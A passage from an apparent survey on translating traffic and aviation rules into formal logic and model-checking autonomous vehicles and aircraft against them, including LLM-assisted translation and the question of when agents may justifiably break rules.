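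Exceptions can also link one rule to another. The same set of formulas forbids abrupt braking without a reason but allows it when the follower is too close to the vehicle ahead. If the programmers left out this exception, a follower might have to break the braking rule to restore a safe distance.

### Testing the formula

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds. Of these vehicles, 62.92% kept the safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. The distance test was lenient for human drivers, since it assumed they react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 10 m/s², so many drivers were probably following too closely. But no court had judged the drivers, so the formula may still be stricter than the law. Lawyers would have to examine a sample of the vehicles that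 failed to find out.

Every vehicle obeyed the rules against stopping, reversing and making U-turns, and the rule on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. Because the situations did not arise, these results show only that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic. A formula that could never detect a U-turn would have scored just as well. Invented cases are needed to test whether the formulas detect violations. For instance, the recordings contained no slip roads, so the researchers used a constructed scenario to test a rule about making room for vehicles joining the motorway. The formula correctly identified the one car that broke the rule.

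A test can also expose a misreading of the law. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues formalised the German rule that an overtaking driver must return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Under their formula, the car starts to return if and only if it has left a large enough gap to the car it has passed. They simulated an overtaking manoeuvre with an existing motion planner. The car obeyed the other overtaking rules but failed this one, because it didn't start to return at the exact moment the gap became large enough. The researchers tried a weaker formula, under which the car may start to return only if the gap is large enough, and the car passed.

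However, a car that stays in the left lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula, because it never starts to return. The original formula did require the car to return, but it was too strict about timing, so the researchers suggest a logic that allows a period for compliance. For example, the car could have to start returning within five seconds of having enough room, though somebody would have to justify that limit.

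### Words that resist measurement

Case law sometimes gives a vague word a usable meaning. German law forbids an overtaking driver to endanger the traffic behind her when she moves into the left lane. The courts have held that she may make a following driver slow down if he can do so safely. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues could therefore define "endangered" in terms of the safe distance they had already calculated.

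Most rules that use the word "danger" are harder to turn into a formula. For example, an aircraft approaching another head-on must turn right if there is danger of collision. To check this, an engineer has to decide how far ahead to predict, what the other pilot will probably do and how close the aircraft may come. A rule about the "likelihood" of an accident also needs a probability at which the duty begins. The aircraft will turn too late if this threshold is too high, and if it is too low, the aircraft will keep turning away from traffic that poses no threat, which may create new conflicts.

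"Due regard" is even harder to formalize. The collision regulations at sea require mariners to have due regard to all dangers of navigation, so compliance depends on what a mariner considered as well as what the ship did. A formula about positions and speeds cannot express what the mariner considered. A developer could require the agent to consult its beliefs about shallow water, weather and nearby ships before it chooses a course, but this list would cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, and the regulations depend on a competent sailor to notice the others.

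Some road rules rely on human competence in the same way. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes a driver stuck behind an obstacle, with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. After waiting a while, she checks the opposite lane and crosses the line. People make such decisions every day without having to define "a while". French law lets vehicles leave the carriageway only in an "absolute emergency", and neither an obstacle nor a long wait obviously qualifies.

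Germany's Road Traffic Regulations also contain a general duty not to obstruct others more than is unavoidable. Maierhofer and colleagues derive specific rules from it. Under one rule, a car with a clear road ahead obstructs traffic if it travels 15 m/s or more below the speed it could properly drive. Each rule covers one way of being inconsiderate, and no list of them will cover the whole duty.

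One of several ways to handle the remaining uncertainty is to write two formulas, one that identifies clear compliance and one that identifies clear violations. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) include an attempt to do this for the word "generally" in the German distance rule. The formula for violations excludes convoys and vehicles moving at 10 m/s or less, because a shorter distance may be lawful in those cases. A person decides the cases that neither formula settles. This suits an investigator, but a moving vehicle still has to act, and the cautious choice is to stay within clear compliance.

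Engineers can also set thresholds from how human drivers behave. Manas and colleagues describe a project that analysed hundreds of lane changes to determine how far a car must stray before it interferes with others. They compare this with how courts judge what is reasonable. The comparison works only where most people obey the law. For example, if engineers had based the safe following distance on what motorway drivers usually do, the formula could have classed tailgating as legal.

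### Two ways to write an exception

German court decisions on the solid white line include a simple example of a rule with an exception. A vehicle's cargo must not stick out over a solid centre line. However, properly stowed cargo may do so if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not be. Temporal logic puts the exception into the condition:

□( solid_line ∧ ¬(stowed ∧ danger_right ∧ ¬danger_oncoming) → ¬cargo_over_line )

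*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) recommends putting everything about the situation in the formula's premise and the duty in its conclusion. A model checker can use the formula directly, but whenever a court recognises another exception, somebody has to edit the formula and check it again.

*Defeasible deontic logic* keeps the rule and its exception separate. "Deontic" means that the logic has operators for duties, here O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that" (no longer "at the previous moment"). "Defeasible" means that one rule can defeat another. The example becomes two rules and a ranking:

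- r1: solid_line ⇒ O ¬cargo_over_line
- r2: solid_line, stowed, danger_right, ¬danger_oncoming ⇒ P cargo_over_line
- r2 > r1

The arrow ⇒ marks a conclusion that holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. If a lorry meets only the condition of r1, its cargo must stay behind the line. If it meets the conditions of both rules, their conclusions conflict, and r2 overrides r1 because it is ranked higher. If nobody knows whether oncoming traffic is in danger, r2 doesn't apply and the prohibition stands. The temporal formula has no such default, because each of its terms must be either true or false.

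Defeasible logic is structured like legislation, and a new exception needs only a new rule and a place in the ranking. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites a project that modelled the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in this logic and tested them on simulated manoeuvres. The logic helps most when one exception affects many rules. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that the Vienna Convention exempts priority vehicles from every traffic rule in their set except the duty to avoid damage. Temporal logic would need an extra condition in the formula for each exempted rule, whereas defeasible logic can override all of those rules with a single higher-ranked one.

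Rizaldi and Althoff decided against deontic logic because they considered it better suited to proving that a legal conclusion follows from given facts than to specifying how a vehicle must behave. They also avoided simple if-then clauses that take facts such as "overtaking" for granted, since a vehicle has to work these out from positions and speeds. This second objection is less serious, because a separate program can compute such facts before any legal reasoning begins. The first is stronger, because defeasible deontic logic in its basic form determines which duties apply in a given situation, whereas the three-second rule for cut-ins concerns a sequence of situations. A developer could use defeasible logic to determine the duties and temporal logic to check whether the vehicle fulfils them.

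Neither notation resolves a conflict between rules that the law leaves unsettled. Researchers have written formulas for the collision regulations between pairs of ships, but in the three-ship encounter that Lercher and colleagues describe, a checker will report a violation whatever the vessel does. Their software uses the regulators' general ranking of the rules to derive a ranking for each encounter. Defeasible logic would need the same information to determine which rule takes priority.

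### Translation by language models

Writing formulas by hand is slow. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the motorway work to German junctions, but Manas and colleagues report that most research covers only part of a traffic code, and that encoding a full one and keeping it up to date remains a daunting task. Language models could speed up the work. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested whether one could translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules. Their prompt leads the model through four stages:

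1. Identify who acts, what they do, under what conditions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it. List any exceptions and unstated assumptions.
2. Describe the traffic scene in ordinary words.
3. Translate the rule into Prolog, using a list of 60 existing terms where possible, and explain the result briefly.
4. Set out the results of all these stages in a fixed format, so that a reviewer can trace how the model read the rule.

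For the rule against crossing a solid white line to overtake in the oncoming lane, the second stage adds that the line separates two directions of traffic, a fact the program needs but the rule does not state.

The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was no longer current when the study appeared, to turn 20 rules from German court decisions on the solid white line into programs. They compared the four-stage prompt with two simpler ones, each containing 19 worked examples. One gave the model the rule in ordinary language and the other in a restricted form of English designed for translation into logic. People then judged whether each program ran and kept the rule's meaning. The four-stage prompt produced correct programs for 15 rules (75%), the ordinary-language prompt for 12 (60%) and the restricted-English prompt for 11 (55%).

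Twenty rules are too few to establish that the new method is better. It got four rules right that the ordinary-language prompt got wrong, and one wrong that the other got right, which could easily be chance. The errors are more informative. On a rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the ordinary-language prompt produced "and" instead of "or". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids starting to overtake when the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line, because they missed the connection between the narrow lane and the prohibition. All three also failed on a rule that a pedestrian may trust that no car will come from the wrong side, which isn't a command to a driver.

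Even a translation marked correct could be unusable in a vehicle. The model often turned a phrase such as "safe distance" into the term *safe_distance* without giving it a value. Zin and colleagues rightly accept this as faithful to the text, but someone else must still decide what distance is safe. Prolog also has no built-in way to express time, so an instruction to stop until the light turns green tended to become a plain prohibition. The model translated many exceptions correctly but didn't consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

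Even the best method mistranslated a quarter of the rules, so experts would need to review every translation. Manas and colleagues describe a more cautious approach, where legal experts write rules in restricted English and an ordinary program converts them into temporal logic, always in the same way. In *SanDRA* (2025), the language model only proposes a driving manoeuvre. A separate checker tests the manoeuvre against formulas that people have written, including one for the safe-distance rule.

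### Who may approve a translation

A model checker compares an agent with a formula, not with the law the formula is meant to express. If the formula is wrong, a vehicle can break the law even though the proof is correct. In the earlier example, a car proven to keep 8.75 m from the vehicle ahead will hit it, and a car proven to obey the weaker merging formula may never leave the left lane. The hardest error to notice is a rule whose condition can never be true, because every vehicle then satisfies the formula.

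Reviewers can catch many of these mistakes by testing the formula on cases with known legal answers, including some that it must reject. They can check that the formula's conditions are sometimes met. They can also ask two teams to translate the rule independently, then use a tool to search for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. None of these checks helps if both teams misunderstand the law in the same way.

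The developer shouldn't have the final say on the formula, because a weaker formula is easier to prove. A panel of lawyers and engineers could do the detailed work and publish the restatement, formula, numerical values and test cases together as a standard. The authority that approves vehicles could then accept that standard for certification. This seems most practical, since that authority already has to judge whether a vehicle can comply with the traffic rules. Governments could also publish machine-readable rules. Manas and colleagues report that in 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration started developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for autonomous vehicles.

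An authority's approval of a formula still wouldn't bind the courts unless a legislature gave the formula legal force. Rizaldi and Althoff argue that a vehicle that provably obeys the traffic rules can't be responsible for a collision, but a judge may decide that the formula used in the proof misstates the rule. The authority would then have to correct the formula, and developers would have to repeat every proof that relied on it.

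## Proving that an agent keeps the rules

Once everyone accepts a formula, a developer can try to prove that an agent satisfies it. Webster, Fisher and colleagues did this for an unmanned aircraft and three British aviation rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). UK policy required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the safety and operational standards of piloted ones. Pilots should follow the Rules of the Air, so the researchers tried to show that a program makes the choices those rules require.

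### Three rules out of 15,000 words

At the time, the Rules of the Air were about 15,000 words long, plus illustrations. The researchers chose three fairly clear rules that apply to an ordinary flight. They left out rules with specific heights and distances, which their models did not represent, and postponed rules that depend on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention.

1. The head-on rule: if two aircraft approach head-on and there is danger of collision, each must turn right. The formula is □(object_approaching → direction_right), or "always, if an object is approaching, the aircraft's direction is to the right".
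2. The left-turn rule: an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless it has other instructions. The formula is □(change_heading ∧ near_aerodrome ∧ ¬told_otherwise ∧ ¬object_approaching → ¬direction_right). In words, if the aircraft is changing heading near an aerodrome, has no other instructions and has nothing approaching it, its direction is not to the right.
3. The taxi rule: an aircraft must not taxi without permission. The formula is □(taxiing → have_clearance), or "always, if the aircraft is taxiing, it has clearance".

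These formulas simplify the rules. The term *told_otherwise* covers a controller's instruction, a ground signal and the pattern of other traffic. The head-on formula has no term for danger of collision, so the component that reports an approaching object has to assess that danger.

The head-on rule and the left-turn rule can conflict. If an aircraft is about to turn near an aerodrome when another one approaches head-on, the head-on rule requires a right turn, which the left-turn rule forbids. The researchers wanted rules that might conflict because these make an agent harder to design and verify. They settled the conflict by adding ¬object_approaching to the left-turn formula, so that the rule doesn't apply when something is approaching. Almost any pilot would agree that the head-on rule should take priority, but the researchers had to add this exception themselves because the wording they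 quote doesn't include it.

### A simple model that reacts

The first model was a set of if-then reactions, which the researchers developed in consultation with engineers at BAE Systems. They wrote it in PROMELA, a language for describing processes that exchange messages, and checked it with SPIN, a model checker for PROMELA. The model has four processes:

- the Executive, which directs the flight and whose decisions the researchers wanted to verify;
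- the Sensor Unit, which reports approaching objects;
- the Navigation Manager, which asks for changes of heading;
- air traffic control, which grants or refuses clearance to taxi.

When the Sensor Unit reports an object ahead, the Executive switches to emergency avoidance and turns right. Once the object has passed, the Executive resumes what it was doing. In the model, the Sensor Unit and the Navigation Manager send messages at arbitrary moments, and SPIN explores every sequence that could result. The model does not include airspace or flight controls. The Executive satisfied all three formulas, and each check took milliseconds.

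### An agent with 44 plans

The researchers then rewrote the Executive as a BDI agent with 44 plans in Gwendolen, a programming language for agents that developers intend to verify. Gwendolen has beliefs, goals and plans built in, whereas a PROMELA programmer would have to build them from variables and processes.

One of the plans handles an approaching object. The agent can use it if it believes that it is in normal flight, and the plan then performs these steps:

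1. Delete the belief that flight is normal.
2. Replace the current direction with "right".
3. Add the beliefs that the aircraft is in emergency avoidance and that an object is approaching.
4. Ask the Sensor Unit and the Navigation Manager for new information.

SPIN can't read Gwendolen, so the researchers used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, and AJPF runs it in a modified virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point and try a different path. *Safe-ROS* (2025) explains that this kind of model checking examines the paths the program itself can take, whereas traditional model checking examines an abstract model.

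AJPF explores the agent's behaviour as follows:

1. The agent looks for new perceptions. The simulated environment chooses at random whether each one arrives.
2. AJPF treats every random choice as a fork and explores both branches.
3. On each branch, the agent chooses and acts, and AJPF compares the result with the formula.
4. If the agent reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, AJPF goes back to an earlier fork and takes an untried branch. The check ends when there are none left.

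This thoroughness takes time. Checking one rule took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds for the PROMELA model.

### What the belief operator adds

AJPF's formulas can refer to what the agent believes. With B for "the agent believes", the three rules become:

- □(B object_approaching → B direction_right)
- □(B change_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise → ¬B direction_right)
- □(B taxiing → B clearance_given)

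In the left-turn formula, the condition ¬B told_otherwise is true whenever the agent lacks the belief that it has other instructions. If a controller tells the aircraft to turn right and the message never arrives, the aircraft can turn left and still satisfy the formula, since the agent made the right decision on the information it had.

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a robot searching for survivors after a disaster. AJPF can prove that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. The robot may still miss a person buried under rubble. But if engineers separately establish that its sensors detect every survivor, they can combine the two results to conclude that the robot leaves only when it has found somebody or the area really is empty.

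AJPF also has operators for goals, intentions and actions, so a developer could require that an agent never intends to do anything it believes will lead to a bad situation.

The belief version of the left-turn formula drops the exception for an approaching object. If the agent believes that an object is approaching while it is changing heading near an aerodrome without other instructions, the head-on formula requires it to believe that its direction is right, and the left-turn formula forbids that belief. Webster and colleagues report that the agent satisfied both formulas, so if the formulas are printed correctly, it must never hold all those beliefs at once. That is possible if the agent stops believing that it is changing heading before it starts to avoid the object, but a reviewer should check whether it does.

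The team's technical report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, has a more obvious slip in its printed taxi formula, where an extra "not" would allow the aircraft to taxi only if it did not believe it had clearance. A regulator therefore needs to read the exact formulas the tool checked, as well as their English descriptions.

### A planted fault

To test whether the method could find a realistic programming error, the researchers planted one. When an object is approaching and the Navigation Manager also wants a new heading, the correct agent deals only with the object. The faulty agent dealt with the object and then changed heading as well. Near an aerodrome, this had the following result:

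1. The Sensor Unit reports an object ahead, and the Navigation Manager asks for a change of heading.
2. The agent turns right and records that an object is approaching.
3. The agent then carries out the change of heading, which near an aerodrome means turning left.
4. The agent now believes that an object is approaching and that its direction is left.

The last step violates the head-on formula, so AJPF found the fault when it checked that formula. A test that sent only one of the two messages would have missed the fault, because the agent handled each message correctly when it arrived alone.

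Finding a fault nobody knew about is stronger evidence than finding one the researchers planted. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports several previously unknown bugs in an agent for controlling a satellite. The researchers found them after failing to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always eventually return to its path. In one case, a request to move to a new position arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the agent tried to go to two places at once.

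However, the head-on formula would miss a different fault, in which the agent ignores every report from the Sensor Unit. In the plan for handling an approaching object, the agent adds the belief *object_approaching*, which is separate from the Sensor Unit's report, only after it has set its direction to the right. An agent that ignored every report would never add this belief, so it would satisfy the formula while flying straight at the other aircraft. A second formula could catch this fault by requiring the agent to turn right within a stated time after the report arrives.

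### Three rules at a road junction

Ten years later, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, used Gwendolen and AJPF for a car at a junction. They chose three of the 14 junction rules in the UK Highway Code:

- Rule 170: watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap before entering.
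- Rule 171: stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap.
- Rule 172: give way to traffic on the main road where there is a give-way sign or a broken white line.

*Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes how to translate such rules into plans. Each action gives the agent beliefs that serve as the guard for the next action. For example, the car looks for road users, and it checks for a gap only if it believes there are no road users.

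In the 2021 study, the researchers first checked a design of the car and junction with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. They proved 18 properties, including that the car never enters the junction while another road user is crossing. Some properties concern timing, such as a wait of one to five time units. The researchers chose these times because the Highway Code does not specify them.

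They then wrote the agent in Gwendolen and proved 12 properties with AJPF. The most useful ones concern the moment when the car enters the junction. With D for "the agent performs the action", one of them is:

□(D enter → (B safe_gap ∨ B new_safe_gap) ∧ B no_road_user)

In words, whenever the car enters, it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. This covers much of what rule 170 is for. It also links a belief to an action, whereas the aircraft's head-on formula only links one belief to another.

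All 30 properties held, but some of them add little to what is known about the car. Six of the UPPAAL properties repeat three others with two or three road users instead of one. Another requires that when the car watches for a road user, the road user is either crossing or away from the junction, which is close to true by construction. Two of the AJPF properties are meant to confirm that the agent applies the right rules after it has stopped at a sign. As printed, neither begins with "always", so on the usual reading of temporal logic their conditions apply only at the start of the run, before the car has stopped anywhere. Both would then be true whatever the agent did later.

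The names of beliefs can also be misleading. When the agent sees a give-way sign, it immediately adds the beliefs that it has given way and that it has stopped, and only then looks for traffic. A proof that it believes it has given way would therefore give a regulator very little evidence of safe behaviour. The property about entering is much better evidence because it requires the agent to have looked.

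The study covers one car on a grid of nine squares and leaves out its speed, path and collision avoidance. The environment randomly determines whether there is a "safe gap". *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) notes that the few existing formalisations of road rules captured timing but not space, and extends a spatial logic to describe junctions.

### How the cost grows

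The two studies compare as follows.

| Study and tool | What it checked | Rules | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues, SPIN | Reactive model with four processes | 3 | Milliseconds |
| Webster and colleagues, AJPF | BDI agent with 44 plans | 3 | Minutes to hours |
| Alves and colleagues, UPPAAL | Timed model with up to three road users | 3 | Up to 0.01 seconds |
| Alves and colleagues, AJPF | BDI agent with 703 states | 3 | 6 to 10 seconds |

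The car's AJPF checks were much faster than the aircraft's, but this doesn't show that the method improved, because the car has a simpler task and the researchers list only 14 plans for it. Webster and colleagues don't say how many states their agent had, so the two studies don't show how the number of states has changed.

Adding a formula takes little extra computation. In the junction study, AJPF used most of its computation to work out what the program could do, which was the same for all 12 properties. Each check examined the same 703 states and used between 598 and 899 megabytes of memory.

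Adding facts increases the checker's work much more. If each perception may or may not arrive, three perceptions can occur in 8 combinations, ten in 1,024 and twenty in more than a million. The combination can also change from one moment to the next. Luckcuck calls the result *state space explosion*, where a checker has too many states to search. A new rule often requires new facts. Alves and colleagues expect the rules on traffic lights to need few new actions, but the agent would have to perceive whether the light is red, amber or green, which could triple the number of combinations. They kept their grid small because model checking works poorly on large ones.

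Developers can limit the growth by dividing the problem. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a team of two rescue robots, one that searches and one that lifts rubble. The researchers check each robot separately and then combine the results by logical proof, so they don't have to explore every combination of the robots' states. This works only if the assumptions that connect the robots are true, such as that their messages arrive.

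The number of rules has hardly grown. When Alves and colleagues compared their work with five other studies of autonomous vehicles, none of them covered more than three traffic rules. More recent projects apply AJPF to different problems and new kinds of robot, but they don't show that it can handle a whole highway code. *Safe-ROS* uses it to verify an agent that acts as a robot's safety function. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests properties such as "the agent will eventually believe that it has reached the goal location", and proposes translating them into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them.

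### What the proof establishes

The aircraft proof shows that the agent's beliefs satisfy the three formulas in every execution of the program, whatever combination of the modelled perceptions it receives. So every decision in the model fits the formulas, given what the agent believes. To conclude that an aircraft obeys the three rules, a regulator also needs evidence that the formulas translate the rules correctly, that the agent's beliefs are accurate, that the model includes every perception the real sensors can report, that the aircraft carries out the agent's decisions, and that its software behaves like the program that AJPF checked.

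The technical report illustrates how much the accuracy of beliefs matters. The researchers rebuilt the reactive model in PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and gave it a sensor that detects 95% of approaching objects. The aircraft then responded correctly in only 87% of the runs in which something approached, probably because a run can contain several encounters and a single miss makes the whole run count as incorrect. With three encounters, for example, the chance of detecting every object is 0.95³, or about 86%. The proof about the agent's decisions would be the same however accurate the sensor was.

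AJPF makes it easier to show that the aircraft's software matches the checked program, because that program can also run on the aircraft. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* lists this as an advantage, and adds that the check doesn't slow the agent down because it is done beforehand. But as Webster and colleagues point out, an existing aircraft's control software may be written in a compiled language such as SPARK Ada. Somebody would then have to model it in Gwendolen or PROMELA, and a proof about an inaccurate model would not be useful evidence.

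Webster and colleagues say that conformity with the Rules of the Air is "one piece of evidence" and is not sufficient for certification. This is a fair assessment, because the sensors, flight controls and other systems all need certification too, separately and together. The study also covers only three rules, and even a proof for all 15,000 words of the Rules would leave out much of what a pilot has to know. The proof is still valuable evidence because it covers every sequence of messages in the model, including the coincidence that exposed the planted fault.

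The researchers go further in their conclusion, suggesting that formal methods could help to show that an unmanned aircraft poses no more risk than existing piloted aircraft. Their experiment offers much less support for this, since it did not measure risk. An agent that always turns right satisfies the head-on formula, but a good pilot would turn left if the approaching aircraft were already starting to turn left. The researchers had to change the formula before they could verify an agent that does the same.

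## Telling rule-following from ethical choice

An unmanned aircraft meets another aircraft head-on. The Rules of the Air require each to turn right, but the other aircraft drops its left wing, which suggests that it is about to turn left. If the unmanned aircraft turned right as required, both would move to the same side, so a sensible pilot in its place would turn left.

Webster and colleagues gave their agent this ability. They rewrote the Sensor Unit so that it reports which way the approaching aircraft seems to intend to turn, and they added plans that use the report. The agent now turns left if the other aircraft intends to turn left, and right if it intends to turn right or if its intention is unknown. The original head-on formula would have rejected this agent, because it required a right turn whenever an object was approaching. The researchers replaced it with:

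□(B object_approaching ∧ B intention_right → B direction_right)

In words, whenever the agent intends to turn right and believes an object is approaching, it believes that its own direction is right. The other two cases have similar formulas. The agent satisfied all three formulas, along with the left-turn and taxi rules.

The researchers changed the agent and then changed the requirement to fit it. A regulator should be wary of this, since a developer could hide any fault by rewriting the formula that exposes it. The change is easy to justify here, but model checking can't justify it.

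Webster and colleagues give two answers on whether the agent broke the rule. They first write that it will disobey the rule in the name of safety. They then write that there is no conflict in practice, because pilots interpret all the Rules of the Air with *airmanship*, the good judgement expected of a pilot. On this view, "in situation A do B" means "in situation A do B, unless B is likely to cause a serious problem". The safety exception in the international Rules of the Air gives this view some support.

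It is harder to say that the agent made an ethical choice. In flight, it only matched a belief to a plan. The researchers had already weighed the options when they wrote the plan. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor divided artificial moral agents into four types: ethical-impact agents, implicit ethical agents, explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents. The middle two matter most here. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher explain that programmers make an implicit ethical agent behave ethically without representing any ethical principles in it, while an explicit ethical agent uses such principles to decide. The aircraft that turns left is an implicit ethical agent at most. An explicit one would hold the principle that collisions are bad, predict the result of each turn and work out for itself that it should go left.

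A regulator can approve an implicit agent's exceptions one at a time. With an explicit agent, the regulator has to approve the principles and the way the agent applies them, including in situations that nobody has listed.

### What settles the decision

Whether a decision counts as compliance depends on which of five things settles it. Dutch traffic law has good examples of several. Prakken examined that law in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* to find out what an autonomous car would have to do to obey it.

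Sometimes the rule has a written exception. Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right at a junction, but drivers on an unpaved road must give way to those on a paved one. So a car on a paved road obeys the law if it doesn't wait for a tractor coming out of an unpaved farm track on its right. A developer can include the exception in the formula and check it like any other rule.

Two rules can also conflict where the law ranks one above the other. If a police officer orders a car to stop in the middle of a junction, the driver must obey the officer but must not block the junction. Another article of the legislation gives officers' instructions priority over signs and rules. Temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest of several conflicting speed limits applies. Where the legislation has no ranking, a court may supply one. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that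 the duty to give way during special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, overrides all the other priority rules. Following any of these rankings is compliance, which a model checker can check. Following the priority that Webster and colleagues gave the head-on rule over the left-turn rule would also be compliance, but only once a regulator had confirmed that priority.

Other rules leave part of the decision to the driver. A yellow light in the Netherlands means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and takes one second to react. It needs about 46 m to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and about 33 m if it brakes firmly at 5 m/s². At 40 m from the light, whether it must stop depends on how hard a reasonable driver brakes. A checker can confirm that the car always stops when the light is at least 46 m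 away and never brakes harder than some limit. Between 33 m and 46 m, it can confirm only that the car follows a threshold somebody chose, not that the threshold is a good one.

In a justified violation, the driver breaks a rule for a reason that the law or the system's ethical policy accepts. For example, a car may be stuck behind a broken-down vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and nothing is coming the other way. Prakken describes passing the vehicle as illegal but socially acceptable, and in graver cases a human driver might plead necessity. If the agent crosses the line, a checker that tests it against the lane rule will correctly report a violation. The checker could instead test whether the agent follows a policy on when to break the rule, such as crossing only when it believes that its lane is blocked and the other lane is clear. Passing that test would show that the agent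 follows the policy, but somebody would still have to decide whether the policy is acceptable.

Finally, an autonomous system may face a choice that no rule covers. Fisher and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash and can hit either a pile of rubbish or the car parked next to it. They suggest giving it a cost function based on the price of repairs, in which harm to a person counts as worse than any damage to property. A proof could show that the aircraft always picks the outcome with the lower cost, but not that it complies with a regulation, because none applies.

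The same manoeuvre can move from one group to another when the law or its interpretation changes. Manas and colleagues describe a formalisation that adds written exceptions to the solid-line rule, and one of them would let the driver stuck behind the broken-down car pass with caution. Dutch law may contain a more general exception. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and the Act ranks above the detailed traffic regulations, so Prakken reads Article 5 as an implicit exception to every detailed rule that would cause danger or obstruction if obeyed. A car waiting behind a broken-down vehicle obstructs the road, so this reading might make it lawful to pass, even though Prakken uses the same manoeuvre as an example of acceptable illegality.

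Developers can also rank the rules themselves, which turns a violation into a conflict that the ranking resolves. Manas and colleagues mention *rulebooks*, which rank ethical rules above traffic laws, so an ethical rule effectively creates an exception to any law it conflicts with. This makes the decision easy to check, but because the ranking comes from the developer, a passing result is not evidence of legal compliance until an authority has accepted the ranking.

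### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, separate ordinary decisions from exceptional ones in a framework with three layers:

- The *reactions layer* handles fast, low-level control, such as an autopilot holding a heading. Engineers can describe its limits mathematically.
- The *rules layer* makes decisions in situations that the designers anticipated, using explicit rules such as the Rules of the Air.
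- The *principles layer* applies general principles and priorities in situations that the designers did not anticipate. The aviation example is airmanship.

Each layer requires different evidence, and some machines don't need all three. A robot vacuum cleaner can treat getting stuck or overheating as a normal event and switch itself off, so its principles layer is trivial. The researchers don't expect automated trading systems to use a principles layer, because these systems trade too fast.

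The hardest part to specify is the trigger that moves a decision from rules to principles. Fisher and colleagues say in their longer paper that the principles layer takes over in exceptional or unanticipated situations that no regulation covers. But they also have it decide whether to violate a rule, which it can only do if a rule exists. One of their examples is driving on the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle, a situation any designer would anticipate.

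The aircraft that must breach an electronic boundary, or *geofence*, to avoid crashing on people shows why the difference matters. The layers might handle it as follows:

1. The reactions layer keeps the failing aircraft as steady as it can and reports that it is losing height.
2. The rules layer applies the rule against crossing the boundary and finds that every permitted path ends in a populated area.
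3. The principles layer ranks harm to people as worse than a breach of the boundary.
4. The agent tells air traffic control that it is going to cross, and crosses.

If the trigger fired only when no rule applies, the agent would never reach the third step, because the rule about the boundary applies. The trigger also has to fire when the agent predicts that every option the rules allow will cause serious harm, so it depends on how good the agent's predictions are.

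The two triggers can also fail together. Fisher and colleagues mention a Qantas flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software with a procedure for each alert would have had a rule for everything it detected. If it predicted no serious harm from any of those procedures, neither trigger would have fired, even though no rule covered the situation as a whole.

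The geofence example may not need ethical reasoning. Fisher and colleagues present it as a test of whether an operator understands how important the regulator considers each regulation. If the regulator has published that ranking, crossing the boundary follows a legal priority between conflicting rules, and a checker can treat it as compliance. Principles can also become rules. One principle the researchers suggest for cars is to move safely to an approved parking area if a problem occurs, and German law already requires something very similar in its minimal-risk condition.

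Regulators could therefore shrink the principles layer by settling common exceptions in advance, but they can't eliminate it, because they can't list situations that nobody has thought of. For the part that remains, Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying the ethical rules if the software represents them explicitly, and otherwise testing the software in scenarios designed to raise ethical problems. But when they reviewed verification methods, they knew of no proposals for testing a principles layer.

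### The same speed for different reasons

A regulator who knows only what a vehicle did can't always tell which layer failed, or whether any did. Suppose four cars travel at 70 km/h where the limit is 50.

| What the agent believes | What it decides | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is 70 | To keep to the limit | Sign recognition or the map |
| The limit is 50, and only speeding up will avoid a collision (true) | To break the rule for a good reason | Whether the authority accepts the reason |
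| The limit is 50, and only speeding up will avoid a collision (false) | To break the rule for a reason that doesn't exist | Detection of other vehicles |
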